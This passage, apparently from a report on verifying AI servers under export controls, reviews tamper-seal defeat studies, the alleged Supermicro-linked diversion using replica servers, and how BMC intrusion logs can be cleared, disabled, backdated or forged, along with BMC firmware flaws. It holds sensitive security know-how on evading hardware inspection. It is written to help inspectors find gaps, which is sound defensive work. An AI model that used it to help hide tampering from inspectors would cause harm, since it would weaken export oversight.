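Roger Johnston's vulnerability assessment teams, first at Los Alamos and then at Argonne, both US national laboratories, ran the largest public tests of seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) examined 79 designs that need no electricity and found ways to defeat all of them. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) extended the work to 94 designs and discussed them as protection for computers. Of the 94, 28 were adhesive tapes, the closest match to a label on a server cover. The others were mostly cables, ribbons, bolts and plastic seals, and three were electronic.

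The team defeated all 94 seals, most of which were in widespread use. It demonstrated one to three methods for each seal, 132 in total, using tools that anyone could buy and one person could carry. Some methods took considerable practice or the hand skills of an average artisan, but many did not. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) followed with a more thorough analysis of 198 seals, and by 2010 the Argonne team had results for 244.

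| Measure | 94 designs (Johnston and Garcia) | 244 designs (Johnston and Warner) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for one attack | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Other figures for time | 3 seconds to 125 minutes | Median 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of the first attack | $56 | $78 |
| Other figures for cost | $0.15 to $750 | Median $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack | Substantially less | Mean 62 cents, median 9 cents |
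| Time to devise the attack | – | Mean 2.3 hours, median 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Among the 94 designs, each extra dollar in price added about one second to the time needed to defeat a seal. Johnston and Warner found nearly the same result across 393 attacks, and more advanced technology did not help much either. Of the 244 designs, 19 percent had a role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material.

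These times are for one person working alone, and in the earlier study for someone well practised, so they exclude the hours of rehearsal. They also exclude the time the intruder spends working inside the server. The averages combine bolt and cable seals with labels, so they are not estimates for a server label. The tests are also old, so a current label may be better than the ones tested. However, newer public tests on this scale do not seem to exist, and the manufacturer's word is weak evidence that a label has improved.

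Johnston and Garcia counted a seal as defeated when the intruder left no evidence that "the inspection protocol used for that seal" could detect. Comparing the seal with photographs under magnification might reveal an attack that a quick look at the number would miss. Their results therefore apply to seals together with their usual inspections, which can be very poor.

Johnston and Warner report that at a security seals symposium in 2006, 71 tamper-detection experts tried to identify tampering that a college student from their team had done to products in tamper-evident packaging. The student used only low-tech methods, and the experts did no better than random guessing. Packaging is not a server cover, but the result is discouraging for any scheme that relies on experienced inspectors to spot tampering. An inspector who is guessing is as likely to pass an opened server as a closed one, so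 an apparently intact seal would provide no evidence that the server stayed closed.

### Better seals and better inspections

Both teams thought that most of the weaknesses were cheap to fix. Johnston and Garcia recommended small changes to the seals and to how people buy, store, install, inspect and dispose of them. They expected many seals to improve dramatically if security staff just knew the most likely attacks and watched for them. Johnston and Warner add that installers and inspectors need hands-on training. For AI servers, inspectors would practise on seals that a skilled team had defeated on the same model of chassis.

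Johnston and Warner's more ambitious proposal is an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret from the start and deletes it when opened. The secret's presence at inspection means that nobody has tampered with the seal. A conventional seal stores evidence of tampering until the next inspection, so an intruder has time to erase the evidence, hide it or fit a new seal. To conceal the opening of an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to recreate a secret they do not know.

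An anti-evidence seal that stores its secret in battery-powered memory would address a weakness of the latch, which can lose its record of an opening when someone removes the battery. Removing the seal's battery destroys the proof that the cover stayed on, and the inspector will treat the missing proof as an alarm.

One prototype seal, the Time Trap, used about $6 of parts. Someone at the site reports the time and a code that the seal computes, and the inspector checks the code on an ordinary computer. Because the code is hard to forge, the inspector does not have to trust the person reporting it, so the owner's staff could do it between the inspector's visits.

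Johnston and Warner acknowledge the drawbacks, which include battery life, false alarms, the handling of secret keys and intruders who get past the sensors. They also complain that nobody is interested in better seals. An anti-evidence seal on a server would be a small electronic device with its own firmware. The inspector would have to supply it, or at least control its secret, and would still have some of the same doubts about it as about the BMC, though the seal would be a much simpler device.

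Seals can still be useful. DC Velocity, a logistics magazine, reprinted the Johnston team's list of common myths about seals, which includes the claim that seals have no value because all of them can be defeated. Their value depends partly on how many servers the owner wants to open. If a trained inspector notices a defeated seal 30 percent of the time, an owner who opens one server will probably go undetected, but an owner who opens ten has only about a 3 percent chance that all ten pass. This assumes that the inspector's chances of noticing each seal are independent. They may not be, since a team that has perfected its method will leave ten equally good seals.

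Seals are better at detecting widespread tampering, such as the removal of chips from hundreds of machines. They give less assurance against an attack like TEE.fail, which may require opening only one server.

### The Supermicro-linked case

Neither a seal nor a log helps an inspector who is looking at a replica. Prosecutors say this happened in the criminal case over AI servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer, that were allegedly diverted to China. They charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

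The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. The company then allegedly had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China without the licence US law requires. When the manufacturer audited the servers in August 2025, non-working replicas allegedly stood in for the missing ones. Photographs in the press release show some of the replicas in a rented warehouse.

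Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. According to the Department of Justice, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas before the inspection, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the replicas, and then repacked everything in the manufacturer's boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them. The department does not say in its press release that the stickers came from real servers.

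The alleged deception also depended on the conduct of auditors. According to the indictment, as reported by the Californian television station KEYT, Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers while the compliance auditor who was supposed to be examining them was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by the Southeast Asian company. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear the company had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

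Sun, one of the three, pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea covers four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

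The account of the replicas is still an allegation against Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports that the trial has been postponed to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating with the authorities. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, reports that an internal investigation found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme.

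The stickers in this case were identity labels, not tamper seals. Identity labels show which machine is which, and their makers have no particular reason to make them fall apart when peeled off. Nobody has alleged that the defendants defeated a seal or secretly opened a server. The use of a hair dryer in this case is not evidence of how well tamper-evident labels withstand heat.

Johnston and Warner distinguish two kinds of tag, their term for a label that identifies an object, and the distinction helps describe what allegedly went wrong. Inventory tags are for situations with no malicious adversary, while security tags are for those where people may counterfeit the tag or move it to another object. A manufacturer's serial-number sticker is normally an inventory tag, but an export inspection has to use it as a security tag, for which it was never suitable.

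An inspector should therefore establish what a machine is, without relying on its sticker, before treating its seals or log as evidence. Switching machines on is an obvious start, because the alleged replicas did not work. The inspector would not have to test all of them. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, switching on 22 chosen at random would give about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspector would have to be in the building and be the one who chooses the servers.

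### Seals compared with switches

Seals and switches both register the movement of a cover, but an inspector has to trust different things in each case.

| | Adhesive seal | Cover switch |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector relies on | The seal, the inspector's records and the inspector's eye | The switch, its wiring and the BMC's firmware |
| How the evidence arrives | Someone visits and looks | The BMC can report it over the network |
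| Server without power | Works as usual | Misses the opening unless there is a latch |
| Time of the opening | Some time between two visits | Often to the second, if the server has power and the clock is right |
| After an authorised repair | Someone has to fit and record a new seal | Someone may have to re-arm the sensor |

The seal's main advantage is that the owner cannot alter it through the BMC. A password, a firmware flaw or a stolen administrator account cannot restore a torn label, and the owner has no access to the inspector's photographs. This makes a seal almost ideal against an outsider with only network access.

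The advantage is smaller against the owner, who has the sealed servers all year, can buy similar labels to practise on and knows roughly when the inspector will come. At Johnston and Warner's median of 43 seconds, one person could defeat the seals on a thousand servers in about 12 hours, not counting the time spent inside them. Erasing a thousand logs over the network would be quicker, but 12 hours of work would not deter a company that owns a thousand AI servers.

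Visits also take the inspector a lot of time. The 27 trays of a DGX GB200 rack need at least one seal each. At two minutes per seal, checking one rack takes nearly an hour, and checking a hall of 100 racks takes 90 hours. Some seals may be hidden until someone slides the tray out, which interrupts the owner's work. An inspector could check a random sample instead, but would probably miss a single opened tray.

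A switch can monitor every tray continuously at almost no cost per reading, but the value of a quick report depends on what the inspector can do with it. Johnston and Warner's rule is that anyone who cannot respond immediately does not need a real-time alarm. An inspector in another country may need weeks to arrange a visit, and by then someone could have removed an interposer. The time of an opening is still useful weeks later because the inspector can compare it with repair records and camera footage, whereas a torn seal found after six months leaves half a year of footage to search.

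## How an opening is recorded, reported and cleared

When an intrusion sensor detects an opening, the BMC can add an entry to the system event log, change the server's current status and send an alert to another machine. A log entry can last for years, while the status may return to normal as soon as someone closes the cover. Administrators can alter both the log and the status with ordinary commands.

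### A log entry in 16 bytes

Suppose a technician lifts the cover of a running server at 14:05:09 on 3 November 2026. The BMC creates an event message that identifies the sensor and what it detected, adds a record number and the time, and stores the result in the log. Under the IPMI 2.0 specification, which Intel publishes, each record is 16 bytes long. In hexadecimal (base 16, where the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15), a record of this opening could be:

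`2A 00 02 15 EA E9 6A 20 00 04 05 51 6F 00 FF FF`

| Bytes | Value | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2A 00 | Record number | 42 |
| 3 | 02 | Record type | Ordinary system event |
| 4–7 | 15 EA E9 6A | Time | 14:05:09 on 3 November 2026 |
| 8–9 | 20 00 | Source | The BMC |
| 10 | 04 | Format version | IPMI 1.5 or 2.0 |
| 11 | 05 | Sensor type | Physical security |
| 12 | 51 | Sensor number | 81, chosen by the manufacturer |
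| 13 | 6F | Direction and event type | The condition began; byte 14 has a code specific to this sensor type |
| 14 | 00 | Event data 1 | General chassis intrusion |
| 15–16 | FF FF | Event data 2 and 3 | Unspecified |

IPMI puts the lowest byte of a number first, so software has to reverse the four time bytes. They become 6AE9EA15, or 1,793,714,709 in decimal, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Intel's *Basic Decoding of a SEL Record* converts a sample time the same way and labels the result UTC, but the IPMI specification defines the time as local. An inspector comparing the log with door-access records has to find out which convention the server follows, because the wrong choice could shift every entry by several hours.

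The first bit of byte 13 gives the direction of the event, 0 when a condition begins and 1 when it ends. If the sensor also reports the cover going back on, the second record has EF in place of 6F, and the difference between the two times is how long the server was open. The last four bits of byte 14 identify the area, such as 1 for the drive bay and 3 for the processor area.

The format is old but still in use. *IPMI SEL 相关表项详情* (2025), part of the documentation for the Chinese BMC firmware project openUBMC, gives the same byte-by-byte layout.

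A record has no field for the server's serial number, so an exported log could have come from another machine unless something else ties it to this one. It also has no field for the name of the person who opened the cover, and no signature that would reveal a later change. IPMI does not require record numbers to be consecutive, so a jump from 41 to 43 does not prove that someone deleted record 42.

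In practice, an entry may also have no usable date. A BMC that has just started may not have the correct time yet, and until something sets its clock, it counts seconds from its own start. Software that treats this count as a date will usually show one in January 1970. This can be a problem for an opening that a latch recorded while the server was unplugged, because the BMC logs it soon after starting.

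### Alerts to other machines

In platform event filtering, IPMI's optional alerting function, the BMC compares each new event with a table of filters. A match can trigger a network alert or an action such as a reset or power-down. If the server supports power-down, an owner could use a filter to switch off the host whenever someone opens the cover.

The owner decides where the alerts go. The BMC can repeat an alert until it receives an acknowledgement, but a machine can acknowledge the alert without logging in, so an acknowledgement is weak evidence that the intended recipient got the message.

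Intel's specification allows for events that the BMC has processed but could not log because the log was full or logging was off. An alert about an opening could therefore reach another machine even if the server's log has no entry for it.

Redfish has a similar mechanism called event subscription. A client registers a web address, and the BMC sends matching events there soon after they occur. Clients can also fetch log entries. DMTF's definition of a chassis includes a link to the chassis's logs and a separate field for its current intrusion status.

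### The current status in Redfish

Redfish reports the state of the cover in an object called PhysicalSecurity. Its main property, IntrusionSensor, has three possible values:

- **Normal:** the sensor detects no physical security problem at this time.
- **HardwareIntrusion:** a door, lock or other mechanism that protects the hardware is in an insecure state.
- **TamperingDetected:** the sensor has detected physical tampering.

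Normal describes the server's state only "at this time", so a server that someone opened yesterday and closed again can correctly report Normal today. DMTF also allows one status to combine several physical sensors, so the value may not show which panel moved. The whole object is optional, and the status can be empty. Inspection software should treat a missing or empty value as unknown, not as a closed cover.

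A second property, IntrusionSensorReArm, determines how the status returns to Normal. With "Automatic", the BMC resets it once the sensor no longer detects a problem. With "Manual", the status stays at HardwareIntrusion until a user resets it.

OpenBMC uses automatic re-arming unless the server's configuration specifies manual. Ly tested both modes on a server platform from Ampere, a processor company. The table applies the results to one sequence of events:

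| Event | Automatic re-arming | Manual re-arming |
|---|---|---|
| Cover comes off | HardwareIntrusion | HardwareIntrusion |
| Cover goes back on | Normal | HardwareIntrusion |
| Cover comes off again | HardwareIntrusion | HardwareIntrusion |
| Someone re-arms the sensor with the cover still off | Not applicable | Normal |
| Cover goes back on | Normal | Normal |

When the sensor is in automatic mode, an inspector who checks the status once a day will almost certainly miss a ten-minute opening. Once the cover is closed, the only evidence of the opening that remains on the server is in the log.

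Manual mode is better for occasional checks, but it also has weaknesses. In Ly's test, the status returned to Normal after the re-arm even though the cover was still off. The status also does not show how many times the server was opened. According to Ly's *Chassis.Intrusion*, the BMC accepts no updates to a manual sensor's status between an intrusion and the re-arm. OpenBMC logs an event only when the status changes, so a second opening before the re-arm probably adds no entry. An owner who does not re-arm the sensor after an authorised repair could then open the server again without creating a new record.

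Both properties are writable, so a user with sufficient rights can set a manual sensor to Normal, or change the policy to automatic and have the BMC do it. DMTF more recently added the state of a chassis's front and rear doors to the standard and made it read-only. A client can lock or unlock such a door through Redfish but cannot overwrite a reading of "Open". Making IntrusionSensor read-only too would make the status harder to falsify through the standard interface, but users would still need some way to reset a manual sensor.

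### Who has permission to change the record

The standard privilege levels for IPMI accounts are, from lowest to highest, Callback, User, Operator and Administrator. "Operator" here means the privilege level, not the organisation that runs the server.

Clearing the log usually requires only Operator level. Moore examined the levels that BMC firmware assigns to commands and found that it assigns Operator to clearing the log, switching the host on or off, and choosing its boot device. Moore cautions that a device may not enforce these levels. GNU's FreeIPMI, a set of command-line tools for administrators, also defaults to Operator for its event-log tool. IPMI normally assigns the same level to adding or deleting log entries, setting the clock and re-arming a sensor.

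A person who restarts servers remotely usually has enough privilege to erase an intrusion entry. In a large data centre, dozens of people could have that privilege. An owner can instead give junior staff User accounts, which can read the log but cannot clear it or restart a server through IPMI.

The host can send commands to its own BMC over an internal connection, and Moore found that OpenBMC runs them with Administrator privilege. An administrator of the host's operating system can therefore clear the log without a BMC account. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts commands from the host, but the owner has to turn it on.

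TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the host's software. On a server without such a filter, an attacker with that control could also erase the log entry recorded when they installed the interposer.

### Clearing the log and deleting entries

Every BMC that provides an IPMI event log must support a command to clear the log, but a command to delete a single entry is optional. The AI processor maker Graphcore lists both commands in its *Summary of supported IPMI commands*.

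Under IPMI, software reserves the log before clearing it and checks that someone has dealt with every entry. If a new event arrives before the clear command, the BMC cancels the reservation and refuses to clear the log, so the software has to start again. This keeps an owner from accidentally losing an unread warning, but it doesn't stop someone from clearing the log to remove an entry they have read.

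Clearing the log can leave two traces. IPMI defines an event called "Log Area Reset/Cleared", which a BMC can write as the first entry in the empty log. The BMC also stores the time of the most recent erasure separately from the entries. An inspector who copies the log and this time at every visit can tell whether someone has erased anything since the previous visit.

Neither the "cleared" entry nor the erasure time shows what was erased or who erased it. Clearing the log again replaces both, so a log cleared ten times looks the same as one cleared once. Many BMCs keep a separate audit log of logins and settings changes, which may identify the account that cleared the log. IPMI does not standardise this audit log, so an inspector would have to check what each model records.

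Deleting a single entry is harder to notice than clearing the whole log. The deletion updates the log's erasure time, but IPMI has no standard event for it, and the rest of the log looks undisturbed. Clearing the log later, with an ordinary explanation, would replace that erasure time.

Intel's IPMI specification also describes an optional counter of the hours a server has been switched on. Unlike the log, which can be cleared, the specification deliberately defines no command to reset or change this counter. Companies use it for warranties and to decide when to replace machines, and a reset would defeat that purpose. IPMI defines no similar counter for openings, though one would be very useful to an inspector. If it read 3 in January and 5 in July, there would be two openings to explain, even if someone had cleared the log.

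The hours counter can help in the meantime. There are 4,344 hours between 1 January and 1 July in an ordinary year. If a server's counter rose by only 4,320, the host was off for about a day, and the owner should be able to explain why. An unexplained shutdown is worth investigating, because someone may have used it to fit an interposer. But a ten-minute shutdown would be hard to spot, especially because some servers lose part of an hour from the count each time they switch off.

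### Re-arming the sensor

Nutanix's *Chassis Intrusion Feature* (2021) explains that the log may show a general chassis intrusion event because someone opened the server to replace a part. After the repair, a technician has to re-arm the sensor on models that do not re-arm it automatically.

The procedure for clearing an intrusion alert varies between manufacturers. One Supermicro customer's alert stayed on after a restart with the lid in place. Supermicro (2018) replied that the customer had to log in to the BMC's web page and click "Intrusion Reset". The Netgate 8300's web page shows the sensor's status but cannot reset it. Netgate supports re-arming the sensor only with command-line tools, run over the network or from the appliance's own operating system, and tells users to fasten the cover first.

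Nutanix presents the lack of a physical reset button as a security feature. A reset requires logging in with administrator credentials, so an intruder who has reached the server cannot do it by pressing a button before leaving. The requirement does not stop the owner, who has the credentials.

Re-arming clears the intrusion status, which an inspector might otherwise use to learn that someone had opened the server since the last authorised reset. It should not remove the original log entry. Supermicro's and Netgate's instructions do not mention a log entry for the reset itself, so an inspector should not count on finding one.

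IPMI's general re-arming rules require a separate management controller to recheck its sensors' conditions when it re-arms them in response to a change in where it sends events. It must then send new events for any conditions that still exist, so if the cover were still off, it would send a new intrusion event. A sensor that did this whenever someone re-armed it would be safer than the manual mode in Ly's test, where the status became Normal with the cover off.

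### Switching intrusion logging off

Some servers have a setting that stops the motherboard from logging intrusions. ASRock Rack's *How to enable/disable the chassis intrusion function by IPMITool?* (2025) explains how to check and change it on the company's motherboards. An administrator can change the setting from the host's operating system or remotely with a BMC username and password.

There are ordinary reasons to disable intrusion logging. The motherboard may be in a case with no intrusion switch, or a worn switch may be filling the log with false alarms. For an inspector, though, disabling logging is worse than clearing the log, because an opening with logging off never produces an entry, while clearing the log may leave a trace of its own.

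IPMI has one standard event for when the BMC stops logging a particular type of event and another for when it stops logging all events. A manufacturer's own setting may not trigger either, and ASRock Rack does not mention any log entry for the change.

An inspector can check whether logging is on now, but it may have been off last week. Testing the sensor likewise shows only whether it works at the time of the test. Without a reliable history of the logging setting, a clean log cannot rule out a period when every opening went unrecorded.

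Alert settings are separate from logging settings. IPMI lets software temporarily suspend event filtering, and during that time the log may record an opening that triggers no alert. A remote monitoring system should therefore read a server's log even when it receives no alerts from that server.

### Changing the clock

The BMC must let software set the clock it uses for log entries, because clocks drift and a server may start with the wrong time after its battery fails. If the log uses local time, someone also has to adjust the clock when summer time begins or ends. Many BMCs can instead get the time from a network server, which the owner usually runs.

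If the clock is wrong, the intrusion entry stays in the log but has the wrong date. The inspector might then match an unauthorised opening to a legitimate repair on another day, or search the wrong hours of camera footage. A clock change can also make the BMC's record of the last erasure misleading, because it uses the same kind of timestamp.

IPMI defines an event for clock changes, which a BMC can log once before the change and once after it. A reader can use the two entries to work out how far the clock moved. But the event is optional, and frequent small corrections would fill the log with harmless entries.

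The order of the entries can also reveal a false date. New records go at the end of the log, so if an entry dated 3 November comes after one dated 5 November, somebody or something moved the clock back. But the order won't reveal a false date that falls between those of the neighbouring entries. An inspector could compare the BMC's clock with a reliable one at every visit, which would detect a clock that is wrong that day but not one that someone has since corrected.

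### Filling the log

An event log has a fixed capacity, which can be small. An example in Intel's specification has room for 215 entries. A failing memory module that added one entry an hour would fill that log in about nine days. Someone with permission to add entries could also fill it deliberately.

When the log is full, some BMCs stop adding entries, so later openings are missing from it. Others record new openings by overwriting the oldest entries, which may erase the record of an earlier opening.

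A log that stops accepting entries should leave good evidence of the problem. IPMI has an "almost full" event, triggered by default at 75 percent, and a "full" event, which a BMC should normally write as the last entry. It also has an overflow flag that shows whether the BMC has dropped any events for lack of space. The flag does not show which events are missing, so an inspector who finds it set cannot assume that they were all memory errors.

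Overwriting is harder to detect because the log always appears to be working. An inspector who knows the log's capacity and has an earlier copy can check whether that copy overlaps with the current log. If the oldest entry in the current log is newer than the latest entry in the copy, entries between them may be missing. If a server produces many errors, the inspector may need to collect its log every few days.

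### Added entries and test alerts

Log entries can come from software as well as sensors. IPMI allows this so that the host's start-up firmware can report errors that the BMC cannot detect. The BMC supplies the record number and, for ordinary events, the time, so someone who wants to backdate an added entry would also have to change the clock.

When host software sends an event to the management controller through the internal connection, it fills in the source field itself, along with the sensor type, sensor number and event data. A false intrusion entry could look the same as a real one. IPMI also has a command for writing a sensor's reading directly, but it works only on sensors where the manufacturer permits it.

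An owner has little reason to fake a single opening, but might fake many to make the sensor look unreliable and a real entry less noticeable. Enough false entries would also fill the log. An inspector who finds a sudden run of intrusion entries should compare their times with records from outside the server, such as camera footage, before accepting that the switch is faulty.

Test alerts appear at the receiving machine but not in the log. IPMI has a command that sends an alert immediately so that administrators can check the network settings. According to Intel's specification, these alerts "are never logged as events". Some BMCs let the sender choose the event details, so a test alert can resemble a real intrusion alert. Redfish also has an action for sending test events to subscribers.

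An alert without a matching log entry could mean a test, a full log, or an opening whose entry someone has deleted. The owner can always say it was a test, but this would be much easier to check if the owner announced tests to the inspector in advance. A test alert checks only the path from the BMC to the receiver, not the intrusion switch.

### Routine actions and their effects

The traces in this table assume that the BMC's firmware behaves as the standards and the manufacturer intend.

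| Action | Legitimate purpose | Trace it should leave | What an inspector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the log | Making room, or removing old errors after a repair | A "log cleared" entry if the BMC supports it, and the time of the latest erasure | All earlier entries, including those for earlier clears |
| Deleting one entry | Removing a known false alarm | The time of the latest erasure | That entry, with no reliable gap in the numbering |
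| Re-arming the sensor | Returning the status to normal after a repair | The original intrusion entry, but possibly none for the re-arm | The status showing that someone has opened the server |
| Switching intrusion logging off | Using a case without a switch, or silencing a faulty one | Possibly a "logging disabled" entry | Any entry for openings while logging is off |
| Changing the clock | Correcting drift or adjusting for summer time | An optional pair of clock-change entries, and sometimes dates out of order | A reliable match with repair records and camera footage |
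| Filling the log | None, but a faulty part can cause it | "Log full" and an overflow flag, or nothing if the BMC overwrites old entries | Either new entries or the oldest ones |
| Adding entries | Letting host firmware report errors | The added entry, normally with the BMC's time | Confidence that an intrusion entry came from the sensor |
| Sending test alerts | Checking that alerts arrive | An alert at the receiver, but no IPMI log entry | Confidence that an alert without a log entry means a deletion |

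## Who controls the management controller controls the record

A "log cleared" entry appears only if the BMC's firmware writes it. Someone who replaces that firmware can control everything in the log. Someone with an administrator account can change much of the log without replacing the firmware, and the owner has such an account from the day the server arrives. An outsider or a lone technician has to gain control of the BMC another way, and security researchers have found many ways to do so.

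### The owner's administrative control

The owner can remove the record of an opening with ordinary administrator commands, without exploiting a security flaw. Altered firmware can hide openings more thoroughly, but it is harder to install.

Manufacturers usually sign each firmware update with a secret key, and the BMC should refuse a file whose signature does not match. An owner without the key would have to get past that check to install firmware that doesn't record openings. OpenBMC is open source, so anyone can change it, and Moore notes that it also runs on the machines of hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. A company that builds and signs its own BMC firmware could change the small program that reads the cover switch and install the result as a routine update.

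The usual severity ratings are therefore a poor guide for an inspector. They run from 0 to 10, and a flaw scores lower if the attacker must already have high privileges. Supermicro rates two flaws that let an administrator install altered BMC firmware at 7.2 each. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) lists a flaw in the update process of IBM's version of OpenBMC at 6.8, and it also requires an administrator account. An owner is already an administrator, while the scoring suits a company defending its servers against strangers. An inspector may therefore have more reason to worry about these flaws than about one rated 10 that only helps strangers log in.

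The owner would find it harder to keep a firmware change secret than to get access to the management controllers. Changing the firmware on thousands of servers would probably involve several engineers, any of whom could report it, though one or two people might be enough to change it on a single server.

### How outsiders and technicians get in

Passwords are the simplest way into a BMC. Rapid7 (2013), a security company, listed the factory logins of seven common BMC products, and only HP gave each unit its own password. Practice has improved since then, but Moore still found 1,442 devices using Dell's old shared password. HPE, the successor to HP's server business, prints each server's password on a pull-out tab, which protects it from strangers on the network but not from a technician at the machine. Moore found 694 HPE servers at 84 organisations still using their factory passwords, nearly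 all older models.

IPMI's login procedure has a weakness that the security researcher Dan Farmer published in 2013. When someone asks to log in under a valid username, the BMC replies with a hash, a scrambled value computed from the account's password, before that person has shown they know the password. They can then test guesses on their own computer, so the BMC has no failed logins to record. This can reveal a short password but not a long random one. Manufacturers cannot patch the problem without departing from the IPMI 2.0 specification, which requires the reply. Farmer also described a mode of IPMI that turns off password checking.

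These problems are still common. Of 40,634 public hosts that answered Moore's IPMI probes in 2026, 59.4 percent gave out a password hash, 18.7 percent accepted a login with no username and 1.7 percent completed a session with no password. Plumb (2026) reports in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that the security company Lava separately found 24,650 public BMCs giving out hashes, close to Moore's count of 24,129.

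An attacker who controls the host's operating system can clear the log without a BMC account and, on some servers, can also read and write all of the BMC's memory. Two older generations of Aspeed's BMC chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, have built-in connections that give the host this access unless the firmware switches them off. Researchers made this public in January 2019, and according to Moore, affected parts continued to ship for years. On such a server, someone carrying out TEE.fail or DDRop could alter the BMC's running software as well as its log.

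A single technician may be able to combine these routes. The job may include a login to the host and a cable connection to the management network, and the technician can also physically reach the BMC's firmware chip.

### Moore's survey of BMC firmware

The broadest recent evidence on BMC security comes from research that Moore presented at the security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON in August 2026. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, converted much of their machine code back into a readable form and searched it for flaws. Language models did a large part of the work, processing 38 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a month. Moore tried to refute each suspected flaw and ruled out most of them. This left 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, 9 of critical severity and 14 of high severity.

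Moore tested nine physical servers from two vendors, so for most vendors the confirmation of these findings must rest on code analysis, emulation or scans. At least one of the project's flaws, a Lenovo one, was already public (todb, 2026, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*). Even so, 123 is probably an undercount. When Moore had eight language models examine the same piece of HPE firmware, only one model found each of two of the 12 tracked weaknesses, which suggests that all eight missed other flaws.

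Most of the findings require a valid login. The exceptions are four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that give a stranger administrator access. Moore estimated how many devices in use someone could take over without a password, before and after counting the new findings:

| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
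| Exploitable without a password, earlier flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Exploitable without a password, new findings included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Give out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The two columns are not directly comparable. About 22 percent of the public hosts were decoys, fake devices set up to attract and study attackers. Moore's scanner detected these and did not test them, but they stayed in the total. Without them, the public rate after the new findings would be about 29 percent, almost the same as on company networks. The public sample also includes other equipment, such as remote power switches, while the company sample is nearly all BMCs.

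Moore's slides also give two figures for the public total, 125,430 and 126,151, and two for the number of public hosts answering IPMI, 40,634 and 50,945. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) puts the earlier rate on company networks at roughly 12 percent, not 8.3. The percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

Moore also has a commercial interest in the result, having co-founded runZero, which sells software that finds a company's devices and ranks their weaknesses. According to Kerner, the company sample came from runZero's customers, who may be more or less careful than other companies. Moore did release the scanning tool as open source, so other researchers can repeat the public scan.

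The company figures are more relevant to AI servers, since an AI company would normally keep its BMCs off the public internet. A well-run AI data centre may do better than the average runZero customer. But even expensive hardware can be poorly secured. Kerner reports that some affected devices carried a million dollars' worth of GPUs and could be reached through a web login with no password.

The rise from 8.3 to 29.2 percent reflects new knowledge about the same devices, which had been exploitable all along. An inspector who accepted a clean log in 2025 may therefore learn in 2026 that a stranger could have taken over the BMC that produced it.

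Kerner described the new flaws as largely unpatched in August 2026. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC and AMI's MegaRAC, and says technical details will follow as the disclosure process concludes. In September, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let someone bypass the login and gain higher privileges. Disclosure does not show that a flaw has a patch, because researchers sometimes publish when a deadline expires, whether or not a fix is ready. Even when a patch exists, it protects only the servers on which the owner installs it.

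### BMC flaws in real attacks

Criminals and spies are also interested in BMCs. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used (CISA, 2025). AMI supplies MegaRAC to many server manufacturers. According to *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, this was the first BMC flaw on the list.

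The flaw lets someone skip the login. According to The Hacker News (2025), it has the maximum severity score of 10, attackers can use it over the network or from the host, and the possible consequences include tampering with firmware. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* traces it to research on a similar login bypass that the company disclosed in 2023. AMI released a fix in March 2025, but each server manufacturer then had to include it in its own updates. CISA's listing is good evidence that someone has attacked BMCs through this flaw, but it doesn't indicate that anyone used it to change a log.

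In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported finding the iLOBleed malware in HPE's iLO 4, the BMC in two older generations of HPE servers. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says that attackers used it to erase the servers of Iranian organisations. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, the malware remained in place when the victims reinstalled the operating system, so the attackers could erase the disks again.

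Updating the BMC did not remove iLOBleed, which blocked the update, reported that it had succeeded, and displayed the new version number. Its one visible fault was that an infected BMC reporting version 2.55 still showed the older login page from version 2.30. Someone who knew both designs could notice the mismatch, but software that collected only version numbers could not.

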